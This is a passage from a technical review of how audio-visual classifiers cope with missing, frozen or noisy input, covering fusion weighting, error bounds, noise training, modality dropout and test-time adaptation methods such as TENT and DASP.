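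Chang and colleagues explain this by the length of a word, since seeing the lips for part of a word helps much more than not seeing them. The model receives about 33 frames a second, so a 0.3-second word spans about ten frames, and losing every second frame still leaves five. Losing half of a 15-second clip in one block removes all lip movements for about two dozen words.

The error rates for the block also suggest that the model can't use the video on either side to make up for the gap. If it treated words inside the block as if the clip had no video, and words outside as if the video were complete, a block covering half the clip would give an error rate of about 30.2, which is close to the measured rates of 29.1 to 30.0.

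The same reasoning applies to an occluded mouth. A hand that covers the lips for a tenth of a second hides a third of a 0.3-second word, while a microphone that covers them for a full second hides several whole words. The number of segments in Hong and colleagues' occlusion recipe should therefore strongly affect difficulty. At 25 frames a second, their three-segment occlusions outlast most words, while the ten-segment ones last only about a quarter of a second. This is an inference from blanked frames, and a cup over the mouth also adds an image of a cup, which the model may misread.

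When a classifier gives one label to a whole clip, the timing of a video dropout matters less as long as the evidence lasts. If a baby laughs for ten seconds, any surviving frame is enough. If a door slams once during the two seconds when the video is gone, the loss is more like that of the missing word.

With no video, the model's error rate is 35.5, two points worse than that of the model trained without video. It learned to rely on lip movements, so blank input makes it less accurate. Chang and colleagues designed a cascaded model that avoids this by falling back on a sound-only path.

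How much worse an audio-visual model does than a sound-only one when video is missing depends on the architecture and the noise. An older recurrent network has an error rate of 51.5 without video, against 46.4 for its sound-only version. A conformer that fuses the modalities through cross-attention, in which one modality selects what to read from the other, has an error rate of 98.3 without video, against 31.8 for sound alone. Losing half the frames gives that model an error rate of 49 to 51, whether the frames are lost alternately, at random or in a block. The ordinary conformer also does worse without video on clean speech, but only slightly, with an error rate of 17.7 against 17.3 for the sound-only model.

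### Frozen frames

None of these four studies freezes video frames. Chang and colleagues blank the missing frames, and a separate face tracker flags them for the model. If the video froze, the tracker would still detect a face and would not flag the frames, so the model would receive images of still lips with ongoing speech.

A test with frozen video would reveal little about some classifiers. CAV-MAE, EquiAV, AudioCLIP and ImageBind each read a single frame per clip in AVROBUSTBENCH, and a repeated frame is a slightly older picture of the same scene. The violence detector is more vulnerable because its video encoder reads windows of 16 frames at 24 frames a second, so any freeze longer than two thirds of a second would fill whole windows with a motionless scene. The weighting scheme of AlMarri and colleagues might not detect the freeze, since each frozen frame comes from clean video and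 only the lack of motion could make the window's features unusual.

Replacing each blank frame in Chang and colleagues' set-up with the last good frame would take little extra work and would show how much worse a frozen camera is than one known to have failed.

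## Why can one noisy input spoil the whole prediction?

Take a late-fusion classifier with two labels, in which each modality returns one score, positive for the right label and negative for the wrong one. The sound of a laughing baby scores +1.0, and a noisy picture of the baby scores −1.5. With equal weights, the fused score is

$$0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times (-1.5) = -0.25$$

so the classifier picks the wrong label, although the sound alone gives the right one. Weights of 0.8 for the sound and 0.2 for the picture change the total to 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5 and repair the error, as would any sound weight above 0.6.

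The noisy picture spoils the prediction because its score is both large and wrong. If the picture classifier returned 0 for a frame too noisy to classify, equal weights would give +0.5 and the right label. But a network trained only on clean pictures has not learned to return 0 for grainy ones, and its score for them can take almost any value.

Weighting each modality by its raw confidence, meaning the size of its score, makes matters worse. The sound gets a weight of 1.0/2.5 = 0.4 and the picture gets 0.6, so the total drops to 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. Modalities also differ in their usual confidence and feature size, which existing dynamic methods tend to overlook, according to *Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning*. If the picture network's scores are normally three times as high as the sound network's, the picture will determine the prediction in most disagreements, whether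 or not it is correct.

Gong and colleagues prove how much change a late-fusion classifier can withstand. If it classifies a clean clip correctly, the smallest input change that can flip its answer has size $R$, with

$$R \ge \frac{\sum_m w_m \xi_m}{\sqrt{\sum_m w_m^2 \tau_m^2}}$$

The sums cover the two modalities, $w_m$ is the weight of modality $m$, and the margin $\xi_m$ is its score for the right label minus its score for the strongest rival. The constant $\tau_m$ limits how fast that margin can change as the input changes. Suppose both margins are 1, but $\tau$ is 3 for the picture and 1 for the sound. With equal weights, the prediction is guaranteed to stay correct for input changes up to size 0.63. The limit is 1.00 with the sound alone, and 1.05 with weights of 0.9 on the sound and 0.1 on the picture. Giving the picture a small weight therefore protects slightly better than ignoring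 it. The guarantee covers the worst possible change, and random noise of the same size usually does less harm.

### Reliance on one modality

A modality's influence also depends on what the network learned to do with it. Wei and colleagues measure this by removing each modality from a trained network, recording how far the outputs move, and scaling the two results so they sum to 2. On CREMA-D, a dataset of clips of actors speaking in different emotional tones, they got 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for the picture.

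The weights that corrected the prediction for the laughing baby also favor one input, the sound. If the fault moves to the microphone, so that the sound scores −1.5 and the picture +1.0, weights of 0.8 for the sound and 0.2 for the picture give −1.0, while equal weights give −0.25.

Some of this reliance is reasonable, because sound is the better single input on CREMA-D, though how much better depends on the training. On clean clips, Cao and colleagues got 58.7% from sound alone and 43.6% from the picture alone, while Gong and colleagues got 60.7% and 56.2%. The 4.5-point gap in Gong and colleagues' results hardly seems to justify giving sound four times the influence.

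Training can create such a bias even when both modalities are useful. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved this for a simplified network that has one layer of neurons per modality and adds their outputs into a score for each class. In their data, every class has a characteristic pattern in each modality, but in a small share of samples the pattern in a given modality is too faint to identify the class. A network trained on one modality learns that modality's patterns, but a network trained on both learns only a subset, favoring the modality whose neurons happened to start closer to its patterns.

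A small head start is enough because, near zero, a neuron's output rises with the third or a higher power of its input. For the third power, the neuron's strength $s$ grows roughly as $ds/dt = s^2$. A neuron that starts at 0.10 reaches a strength of 1 at time 9, while one that starts at 0.08 reaches only 0.29. By then the network classifies most training samples correctly, so little error remains to drive further learning, and the slower neuron stays weak.

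Noise in one modality can therefore spoil a prediction that the other could have gotten right. If sound won the competition for a class and noise then hides the sound, the picture encoder contributes little, however clear the picture is. Huang and colleagues did not test added noise, but they found encoders that were this weak on some classes in an experiment with product images and text. They scored each modality separately using the jointly trained encoders. Image accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", where an image classifier trained alone had had some success.

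The proof covers one-layer encoders and one way of fusing them. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) treats as an open question whether it extends to other fusion strategies and realistic networks. The paper also points out that a fused model's responses cannot reveal competition, because it has already happened, so measuring it requires a competition-free reference for each modality. By that standard, the figures of 1.6 and 0.4 measure reliance but don't show what causes it.

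### Corrupted squares in cross-modal attention

Late fusion combines the modalities only at the last step, so a low weight on the noisy one can still undo the damage. CAV-MAE mixes them earlier, in a joint layer that processes 512 spectrogram patches and 196 image patches together. For each patch, the layer computes a match score with every patch, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the patches' contents.

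Suppose a sound square compares itself with two others, a clean one with a match score of 2 and a noisy picture square with a score of 0. The weights are proportional to $e^2$ and $e^0$, so the clean square gets 88% of the weight and the noisy one 12%. If the noise raises the second score to 3, the noisy square gets 73%. The weights must add up to one, so the layer cannot ignore every square, even when all of them are bad. The sound features then contain noise from the picture, and lowering the picture's weight later does not remove it.

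Maharana and colleagues attribute CAV-MAE's losses when both inputs are damaged to this kind of failure, in which severe noise weakens the attention between sound and picture. They also measured attention on VGGSound clips with Gaussian noise, averaging over the layer's 12 parallel attention heads. With both inputs corrupted, the average weight from sound to picture squares rose from 13.09 to 20.04 ten-thousandths over 100 time steps. Equal attention to all 708 squares would give 14.1 ten-thousandths. If the figures are averages per pair of squares, the picture's share of the sound squares' attention rose from about 26% to 39%. With only the sound corrupted, attention from the picture to the sound began to rise, so attention again shifted towards a damaged input.

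These measurements are weak evidence about an ordinary trained model, because the model tested was running READ, a method that updates the attention parameters on unlabelled test clips. A frozen model's attention would not drift in this way. Comparing a frozen model's attention on clean and corrupted copies of the same clips would test the explanation directly.

### The error bound for dynamic fusion

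If the weights are the problem, choosing them for each clip looks like the solution. Zhang and colleagues give the theoretical case for it with an upper bound on the expected loss of a late-fusion classifier $f$ on new data:

$$\mathrm{GError}(f) \le \sum_m \mathbb{E}(w^m)\hat{E}(f^m) + \sum_m \mathbb{E}(w^m)\mathfrak{R}_m(f^m) + \sum_m \mathrm{Cov}(w^m, \ell^m) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

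- The first sum is the loss of each single-modality classifier on the training data, multiplied by its average weight.
- The second uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a type of classifier can fit random labels. A flexible classifier can score well on its training data by luck, so it gets a larger allowance.
- The third is the covariance between a modality's weight and its loss $\ell^m$ on the same sample. It is negative if the weight tends to fall when the loss rises.
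- The last allows for the limited number $N$ of training samples. $M$ is the number of modalities, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof starts from the fact that the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$ for a score $s$ in favour of the right label, is convex. The loss of a weighted average of scores is therefore at most the weighted average of their losses. On the laughing-baby clip, the loss is 0.31 for the sound and 1.70 for the picture.

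| Weights (sound, picture) | Fused score | Loss of fused score | Weighted average of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | +0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.97 | 1.15 |

Averaging the right-hand column over many clips produces a covariance term, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Suppose half the pictures are clean, with a loss of 0.2, and half are noisy, with a loss of 1.8. With a constant weight of 0.5, the pictures contribute 0.5 on average. Weights of 0.8 on clean pictures and 0.2 on noisy ones have the same mean but reduce the contribution to 0.26, so the covariance is −0.24. Weights of 0.4 on clean pictures and 0.6 on noisy ones would make the covariance +0.08.

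A constant weight has zero covariance with anything. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dynamic fusion has a bound no larger than static fusion's if, for every modality,

$$\mathbb{E}(w^m_{\text{dynamic}}) = w^m_{\text{static}} \quad \text{and} \quad r(w^m_{\text{dynamic}}, \ell^m) \le 0$$

where $r$ is the correlation coefficient. The first condition keeps the average weights the same, and the second makes the covariance zero or negative.

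### Why a smaller bound can come with more errors

The two invented clips below satisfy both conditions, yet dynamic fusion makes an error that static fusion avoids.

| Clip | Sound score | Picture score | Fused, equal weights | Dynamic weights (sound, picture) | Fused, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.10 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.12 |
| B | −2.0 | +3.0 | +0.50 | 0.4, 0.6 | +1.00 |

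Each modality's weight averages 0.5 and is higher on the clip where that modality has the lower loss. The weighted average of losses falls from 0.94 to 0.89, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. These conditions concern how each modality's loss varies across clips, but a correct label depends on how the modalities compare within one clip. On clip A, the sound gets more weight because its loss is lower than usual, even though it still favors the wrong label.

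The proof's convexity step also requires weights that are non-negative and add up to one, which QMF's weight formula does not enforce. If two classifiers both give the right label a score of 10 and each has a weight of 0.1, the fused score is 2 and its loss is 0.13. The weighted sum of the two losses, which is supposed to be an upper limit on that loss, is only about 0.00001.

A more serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, which lets them use the training loss to bound the test loss. That step fails if a model trains on clean photographs and is tested on grainy ones. The theorem strictly covers only systems whose training data already include the noise in the test data, but the main QMF experiments train on clean data.

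Cao and colleagues object that the first two sums are not fixed either, since the single-modality classifiers also change, so a negative covariance does not ensure a smaller bound. Their bound adds the covariance between each modality's weight and the other modalities' losses, so that a microphone's weight should rise when the camera's loss does. With two modalities and weights that add up to one, however, the covariance terms reduce to those of Zhang and colleagues, because one weight falls by as much as the other rises. Cao and colleagues' bound avoids the condition on average weights by replacing those weights with 1, which makes it looser.

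They also checked how many of 50 networks, trained on NYU Depth V2 with different random seeds, met their covariance requirement. Without noise, a simple version of their weights met it in a little over half of the networks, and the full version met it in at most about 90%. For the remaining networks, the theory did not predict an advantage.

### Do the weights track the loss?

The loss can't be computed at test time because the label is missing. QMF instead estimates uncertainty with the energy score, $u = -\ln \sum_k e^{f_k}$, where $f_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, and lowers an input's weight linearly as $u$ rises. Flat scores of (1, 1, 1) give −2.10 and peaked scores of (3, 0, 0) give −3.09, so the peaked prediction counts as more certain. If noise produced scores of (5, 0, 0) for the wrong class, the energy score would be −5.01 and the noisy input would get the highest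 weight of the three.

Zhang and colleagues found that the plain energy score did not track the loss closely enough, so they added a training penalty. It uses each training sample's loss for each modality, averaged over training because almost every training loss is near zero by the end. For any two samples, the penalty applies unless the sample with the higher weight has a lower average loss, by at least the difference in weight. The network learns which clean samples are hard, but it sees no examples of noise.

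They then measured the correlation between weights and losses on Food-101 test samples. The figures below are magnitudes, so a higher one means the weight follows the loss more closely.

| Source of the weights | ε = 0 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.391 | 0.433 | 0.486 |
| Plain energy score | 0.272 | 0.429 | 0.510 |
| Entropy (how evenly the probabilities spread) | 0.397 | 0.420 | 0.452 |
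| Evidence theory, as in TMC | 0.157 | 0.136 | 0.265 |
| QMF | 0.498 | 0.652 | 0.735 |

QMF's weights follow the loss best, and the match improves as the noise grows. By the squared correlations, they account for about 25% of the variation in loss on clean data and 54% at ε = 10. The rise is probably easier to achieve than it looks, because at that noise level half of the photographs are unreadable and the others are intact, so an estimator only has to separate two very different groups. Even the highest class probability reaches a correlation of 0.486, so raw confidence can still be useful on average, although it failed on the laughing-baby clip.

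Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they found only mild correlations on the indoor-scene datasets NYU Depth V2 and SUN RGB-D. They also acknowledge that their theory assumes the uncertainty estimate rises with the loss, which they cannot guarantee because earlier work showed that detecting unfamiliar inputs is impossible to learn in some settings. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) makes a similar objection to the whole family of methods. No dataset contains true uncertainty values, so the methods learn from stand-ins, such as output variance, that may not reflect reliability. Schemes that use attention or learned gates instead of uncertainty tend to favour the dominant modality because they respond to signal strength.

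The clearest evidence for dynamic weights comes from samples on which the two single-modality classifiers predict different labels. On MVSA, Cao and colleagues found that static late fusion got 60.6% of these right, QMF 73.5% and their own method, PDF, 77.5%. On Food-101 the figures were 89.3%, 93.8% and 95.5%. The methods train their single-modality classifiers differently, so each is scored on a different set of disagreements, which could explain some of the gap.

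### Very faint noise, very strong noise and double suppression

Wei and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates fail at both low and high noise. They added noise to the images in CREMA-D and tracked the weight that probabilistic embedding gave them. This method represents each feature by a mean and a variance, and treats the variance as uncertainty. The images' weight hardly changed below σ = 4, and it was still considerable above σ = 10, where the images were severely corrupted.

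The second failure, keeping weight on a ruined picture, matters more. This is the mistake in the laughing-baby example, where any picture weight above 0.4 gives the wrong label. If faint noise leaves the picture classifier's answers intact, the weight should stay the same.

Wei and colleagues also object that dynamic weights add to a bias the network already has. If the network's reliance is 1.6 on the sound and 0.4 on the picture, equal nominal weights give the picture only 20% of the influence. If slight grain then lowers the picture's nominal weight to 0.3, its share falls to about 10% (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, against 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 for the sound). They call this dual suppression.

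Their remedy has two parts. The noise estimator, a small network, learns during the second half of training from Gaussian noise of known strength, and it takes only the variance of the features as input. The reliance correction divides out the model's reliance on each modality:

$$\frac{w^1}{w^2} = \frac{1/(\rho^1 \alpha^1)}{1/(\rho^2 \alpha^2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the square of the predicted noise strength and $\alpha$ is the reliance. At equal noise, reliance of 1.6 and 0.4 leads to weights of 0.2 for the sound and 0.8 for the picture, so that both end up with the same influence. As noise in the picture grows, its weight falls smoothly towards zero.

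Removing either part lowers accuracy at ε = 5:

| Accuracy at ε = 5 (%) | MVSA | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.9 | 67.5 | 66.4 |
| Without the noise estimator | 74.6 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Without the reliance correction | 75.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Wei and colleagues' claim that removing the reliance correction hurts performance most holds only on CREMA-D, where the imbalance is strong. On the other two datasets, the noise estimator contributes more. The correction also aims to give the modalities equal influence, which is a questionable target when one modality carries more evidence, as sound does in CREMA-D.

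Noise of the same strength can hide a small object but leave a large one recognisable, so its strength alone does not show how much it harms the prediction. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with rare classes. Their samples can look uncertain because the network has seen few of them, so the method may give a good input too little weight. It is likely to give a frozen camera too much weight, because the repeated frames contain no added noise.

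## Do noise training, modality dropout and test-time adaptation help?

Changing the fusion weights does not improve the encoders. Developers can also deliberately corrupt the training data, or update the model on the noisy data it receives in use. Both approaches raise accuracy under the faults they were designed for, but updating a model in use can also severely reduce the accuracy of a classifier that was working.

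### Training on damaged copies

In the usual recipe, the software corrupts each training clip with some probability $p$, picks the type and strength of the corruption at random, and keeps the label. The network then minimises

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\ell(f(c(x)),y)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $c$ is a random corruption. A clip of baby laughter might come with a vacuum cleaner on one pass through the data, blurred on the next and untouched on the third. The first term keeps clean clips in view. The second covers only the corruptions on the developer's list.

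The gain can be large when the training and test noise match. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, training on the corrupted mixture added about eight points on Food-101. In *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains carry over to other noise. They trained a speech recogniser, CAV2vec, on sound and lip movements from 433 hours of TED talks. During training they applied Hong and colleagues' picture faults (objects over the mouth, blur and Gaussian noise) to 10% to 50% of each video, and mixed babble, music, other speech or natural sounds into the audio. For testing they added faults absent from training: hands over the mouth, pixelated faces, and background noise from places such as cafés and metro stations.

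CAV2vec starts from AV-HuBERT, an existing audio-visual speech model, and adds a training stage that uses two copies of the network. The "teacher" copy receives the clean clip and the "student" copy receives the damaged one. Training moves the student's features for the damaged frames towards the teacher's features for the same frames, while the teacher's weights follow a slow moving average of the student's. The student also learns to reproduce the teacher's features for the clean sound from damaged video alone, and for the clean video from damaged sound alone. The model then goes through ordinary training with transcripts, again on damaged clips.

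The table shows word error rates in per cent, averaged over the types and levels of background sound. AV-RelScore is Hong and colleagues' reliability-scoring method, rebuilt on AV-HuBERT.

| Picture fault | Background sound | AV-HuBERT | AV-RelScore | CAV2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types used in training | Types used in training | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Hands over mouth | Types used in training | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
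| Pixelated face | Types used in training | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Types used in training | New places | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Hands over mouth | New places | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Pixelated face | New places | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

CAV2vec's lead is about as large on faults that were not used in training as on those that were. But the new faults were hardly harder than the old ones. AV-HuBERT, for example, makes fewer errors on pixelated faces than on the fault types used in training. A hand over the lips resembles a cup over the lips, pixelation resembles blur, and café noise resembles babble, so the table is good evidence of transfer to faults similar to those in training but little evidence of transfer to others, such as a frozen camera.

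Kim and colleagues also trained every competing model on damaged clips in the final stage, so the table shows the benefit of the extra stage, not of noise training as a whole. Most of that benefit comes in heavy noise. With babble at −10 dB and familiar picture faults, the error rate falls from AV-HuBERT's 30.6% to 25.8%, and at 10 dB from 2.1% to 1.8%.

Training on damaged data seems to do little harm to performance on good data. With clean sound but a damaged picture, CAV2vec's error rate is 1.5 and AV-HuBERT's is 1.6. Kim and colleagues also raised the damaged share of the training data from 10% of the video and 30% of the audio to 70% and 90%. The error rate fell from 7.4 to 6.5 where noise was at least as strong as speech, rose from 2.0 to 2.1 where speech was stronger, and stayed at 1.6 with clean sound. They treat this as a trade-off and chose a moderate share, but the 0.9-point gain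 is much larger than the 0.1-point loss.

### Training without one modality

Modality dropout removes a whole input at random during training, so that the network gets practice at working without it. For video $v$, the network receives

$$v' = z\,v, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$$

where $z$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The software can draw one $z$ for the whole clip or a separate one for each frame. A variant keeps both inputs half of the time and removes the sound or the video a quarter of the time each.

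A cascade builds the fallback into the architecture. An audio network processes the sound, and a second network on top of it combines the result with the video. If there is no video, the system skips the second network:

$$\mathrm{output} = \begin{cases} A(a) & \text{if the video is missing} \\ B(A(a), v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the audio network and $B$ is the audio-visual one. If developers train $A$ first, freeze it and then train $B$, the system without video does exactly as well as an audio-only model. Chang and colleagues at Google found they could also train both parts together, choosing the route at random for each clip.

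The table gives word error rates for their conformers, again with babble as loud as the speech.

| Training method | Complete video | Every second frame missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Ordinary audio-visual | 25.0 | 25.9 | 35.5 |
| Dropout of whole videos | 24.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Dropout of single frames | 27.6 | 27.6 | 32.5 |
| Dropout of video or sound | 23.6 | 25.4 | 33.6 |
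| Cascade | 26.1 | 28.7 | 31.1 |
| Cascade, trained in two passes | 30.1 | 31.9 | 33.5 |

With no video, the cascade makes the fewest errors (31.1), followed by dropout of whole videos (31.7). Both beat the audio-only baseline, so training with video improved even the processing of audio. With complete video, the cascade is 1.2 points worse than the ordinary model and 1.8 points worse than dropout. At this noise level, dropout makes fewer errors overall than the cascade unless more than about 75% of the clips lack video.

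Chang and colleagues conclude that a cascade need not sacrifice accuracy when video is present. Their cascade matched an ordinary model with the same 25 layers at three of their four noise levels, but not at the noisiest, where lip movements matter most.

Of all the architectures tested, only the cascade with whole-video dropping never did worse than its audio-only baseline at any noise level or pattern of missing video. By contrast, when the older recurrent network had no video, dropout lowered its error rate only from 51.5 to 48.1, still above the 46.4 of its audio-only version.

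Dropping single frames worked worse because training included few or no examples of some test conditions, a problem that applies to noise training generally. The best setting removed 90% of the frames, but a 512-frame clip still had only about a $10^{-24}$ probability of losing all of them, so the model had practically no training examples of a camera that was off. Complete videos were also rare in training, and the model made fewer errors with an eighth of the frames missing (26.5) than with none missing (27.6).

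The cascade relies on the flag that marks missing video, so it still sends blurred or frozen frames through the audio-visual path, and the guarantee does not hold for them. The design also requires audio, so if the microphone could fail too, the classifier would need a second fallback path that uses only video.

### Entropy minimisation, step by step

Noise training and dropout require a guess about which faults will occur. Test-time adaptation updates the trained model on the faulty data themselves, without labels. Most methods descend from TENT, which works in a loop:

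1. A small batch of unlabelled clips arrives, and the classifier computes a probability $p_k$ for each class $k$.
2. The software computes the entropy of each prediction, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has them all.
3. It calculates how a small change in certain parameters would change the average entropy. TENT restricts itself to the normalisation layers, where each feature has a learned multiplier and offset.
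4. It moves those parameters one small step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and then takes the next batch.

A prediction of 80% laughter and 20% crying has an entropy of 0.50, while one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, so the update pushes the classifier from the first towards the second. With two classes and a score $s$ in favour of laughter, the slope is

$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,p(1-p)$$

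Each step therefore raises a positive score and lowers a negative one. The formula doesn't use the true label, so if noise has led the model to give a laughing baby an 80% probability of crying, the same step raises that probability.

The method can still help because low-entropy predictions are right more often than high-entropy ones and all clips share the same parameters. If noise shifts the features of every clip in a similar way, a correction based on the clips that the classifier gets right also shifts the features of uncertain clips back.

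### Why TENT collapses under joint noise

Maharana and colleagues ran these methods on CAV-MAE with the linked corruptions of AVROBUSTBENCH at severity 5. The table gives accuracy on VGGSound in per cent, and its last three columns are averages over the fifteen corruptions. The same classifier scores 65.5% on clean clips.

| Method | Gaussian noise on both | Both damaged | Sound damaged | Picture damaged |
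|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.4 | 35.5 | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| TENT | 1.0 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 55.6 |
| SuMi | 22.2 | 35.6 | 50.2 | 56.0 |
| EATA | 37.2 | 43.0 | – | – |
| READ | 38.3 | 38.7 | 53.3 | 55.2 |
| AV2C | 38.3 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 55.2 |

Under joint Gaussian noise, TENT reduces accuracy from 20.4% to 1.0%. Four out of five predictions are wrong at the start, so most of the updates reinforce errors. A classifier can also minimize entropy by giving every clip the same label with full confidence, which would score about 0.3% with 309 classes of similar size. *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting* (Maharana, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) reports longer tests in which TENT ends at 0.28% on VGGSound and 2.00% on Kinetics50, a 50-class subset of Kinetics, which are the scores of a classifier that always gives the same label.

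Maharana and colleagues blame the normalisation layers, which overfit the test data and have little direct effect on fusion. EATA updates the same layers as TENT but reaches 37.2%, which suggests that the choice of clips matters more. It skips or gives less weight to clips with high entropy and clips whose predictions resemble earlier ones.

Low starting accuracy does not fully explain the collapse either. Without adaptation, the classifier scores 46.8% on frost and 48.5% on spatter. With TENT, it scores 7.3% on frost and 47.5% on spatter. Kinetics-Sounds has a higher starting accuracy and less than a quarter as many test clips, and TENT barely changes the average there, from 58.2% to 58.3%.

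READ, which updates attention weights in the fusion layer, also changes the loss. It minimises $-p \ln p$, where $p$ is the highest class probability. This function peaks at $p = 1/e \approx 0.37$, so an update makes a prediction more confident above that value and less confident below it. This keeps the model from becoming confident in very uncertain predictions. A second term rewards spreading the predictions in a batch over many classes, which counters the tendency to predict a single label for every input.

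### One damaged modality or two

READ is designed to shift attention towards whichever modality is still clean, but when both inputs are damaged there is no clean one to favour. On average, it gains 2.8 points with damaged sound and 3.2 points with both damaged, but it recovers about 19% of the lost accuracy in the first case and only 11% in the second.

READ's results also become erratic. It gains 17.9 points on joint Gaussian noise, one of its best cases, but loses 16.5 points on the underwater corruption, 5.4 on speckle noise and 4.4 on compression. AV2C, Maharana and colleagues' own method, combines READ's attention updates with EATA's preference for low-entropy clips. Its average of 44.1% is the highest, but is still 21 points below the clean score. When only the picture is damaged, none of the methods improves on the unadapted model.

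Guo and Jin (2025) argue in *Smoothing the Shift* that adapting a model directly to clips with both inputs damaged changes its parameters so much that it loses what it learned in training. In their experiments, a model that adapted first to clips with one damaged input and then to clips with two did better than one that adapted directly to clips with two.

Their method, SuMi, imitates that order. It looks at the quartiles of the feature values, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and at step $t$ of $T$ it uses mainly clips whose features lie between

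$$Q_1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\tfrac{t}{T}(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad \text{and} \quad Q_3 + \tfrac{3}{2}\tfrac{t}{T}(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

so that the range widens and admits more unusual clips as testing goes on. The formula requires the length of the test in advance, which a camera in daily use doesn't have. On AVROBUSTBENCH, SuMi gains 2.8 points on Kinetics-Sounds and nothing on VGGSound.

### Corruptions that change during use

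Most early tests restore the original model before each new corruption, but a device in use gets no such reset. In *Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation*, He, Guo and Jin (2026) compared adaptation with and without these resets and added a stream in which the corruption alternates between picture and sound. DASP is their own method. TSA (2025) trains a small routing network to choose which modality to adapt.

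| Accuracy (%) | VGGSound, damaged sound, reset | VGGSound, damaged sound, no reset | VGGSound, alternating | Kinetics50, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 25.6 | 25.6 | 47.2 | 62.6 |
| TENT | 4.5 | 2.3 | 34.3 | 47.4 |
| EATA | 29.4 | 37.4 | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| READ | 32.4 | 21.8 | 46.3 | 63.7 |
| TSA | 34.7 | 35.2 | 12.8 | 63.9 |
| DASP | 39.7 | 39.6 | 52.5 | 67.3 |

READ adds almost seven points on corrupted audio with resets, but ends below the unadapted model without them. EATA, a 2022 method for single-modality models, gains from the longer run and is only 1.5 points behind DASP on the alternating VGGSound stream.

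TSA performs about as well as the others on the first five of 21 corruptions, then suddenly fails. It scores 0.8% on traffic noise and never exceeds 5.1% afterwards, even on blurred pictures that the unadapted model classifies with 57% accuracy. That 0.8% is about 112 correct clips out of 14,046. At its usual accuracy on traffic noise, TSA would classify that many correctly in the first 350 clips, so it must have failed early in that block.

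DASP first works out which modality is damaged. Entropy is a poor guide here, because on VGGSound the damaged sound still produces lower entropy than the intact picture. He and colleagues instead measure redundancy, the average squared correlation between different features in a batch:

$$R = \frac{1}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$. Noise tends to make an encoder's features move together, which raises $R$. If one modality's redundancy exceeds the other's by at least 0.05, DASP treats it as damaged and switches in a large correction layer for it. Otherwise it updates only a small layer and penalises any drift from the original model's predictions.

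The direction of this asymmetry matters. On Kinetics50, DASP averages 68.4% over three streams, but 61.9% with the roles of the two modalities swapped, which is below the unadapted model's 63.9%. DASP diagnoses damage by comparing the two modalities with each other, so if rain damaged both equally, the difference would be close to zero and DASP would treat both as clean. He and colleagues damaged only one modality at a time, so they did not test this case.

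Maharana, Mehra and colleagues tested streams in which both video and audio are corrupted. Their method, AVReCAP, saves copies of the fusion layer's attention weights, along with the mean and variance of each colour channel and each of the 128 sound bands in the input. When a new batch's statistics resemble a stored set, AVReCAP reloads the weights saved with that set instead of continuing from the latest ones. On VGGSound with joint corruptions, its accuracy is 6.28% higher than the unadapted model's, while most competing methods score below the unadapted model.

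After the models adapted to fifteen joint corruptions in a row, accuracy on clean VGGSound clips had dropped by 27.9% with READ and by 2.9% with AVReCAP. This drop is the main drawback of adapting without resets, and a test that scores only noisy clips would miss it.

The damage from test-time adaptation varies with the set-up. On the Kinetics50 stream of video corruptions, READ scores 61.1% in He and colleagues' paper, slightly above the unadapted model, and 49.5% in Maharana, Mehra and colleagues' paper, ten points below it. TENT scores 41.8% in the first paper and 11.3% in the second. Both papers use the same learning rate, but the first uses batches of 64 clips and the second uses 32, which doubles the number of updates and makes each one noisier. Batch size may well account for the gap, and a result for an adaptation method is of little use unless the batch size is reported. The learning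 rate and the thresholds also need tuning, and tuning them on the test noise would inflate the method's score.

### Methods that keep statistics of clean data

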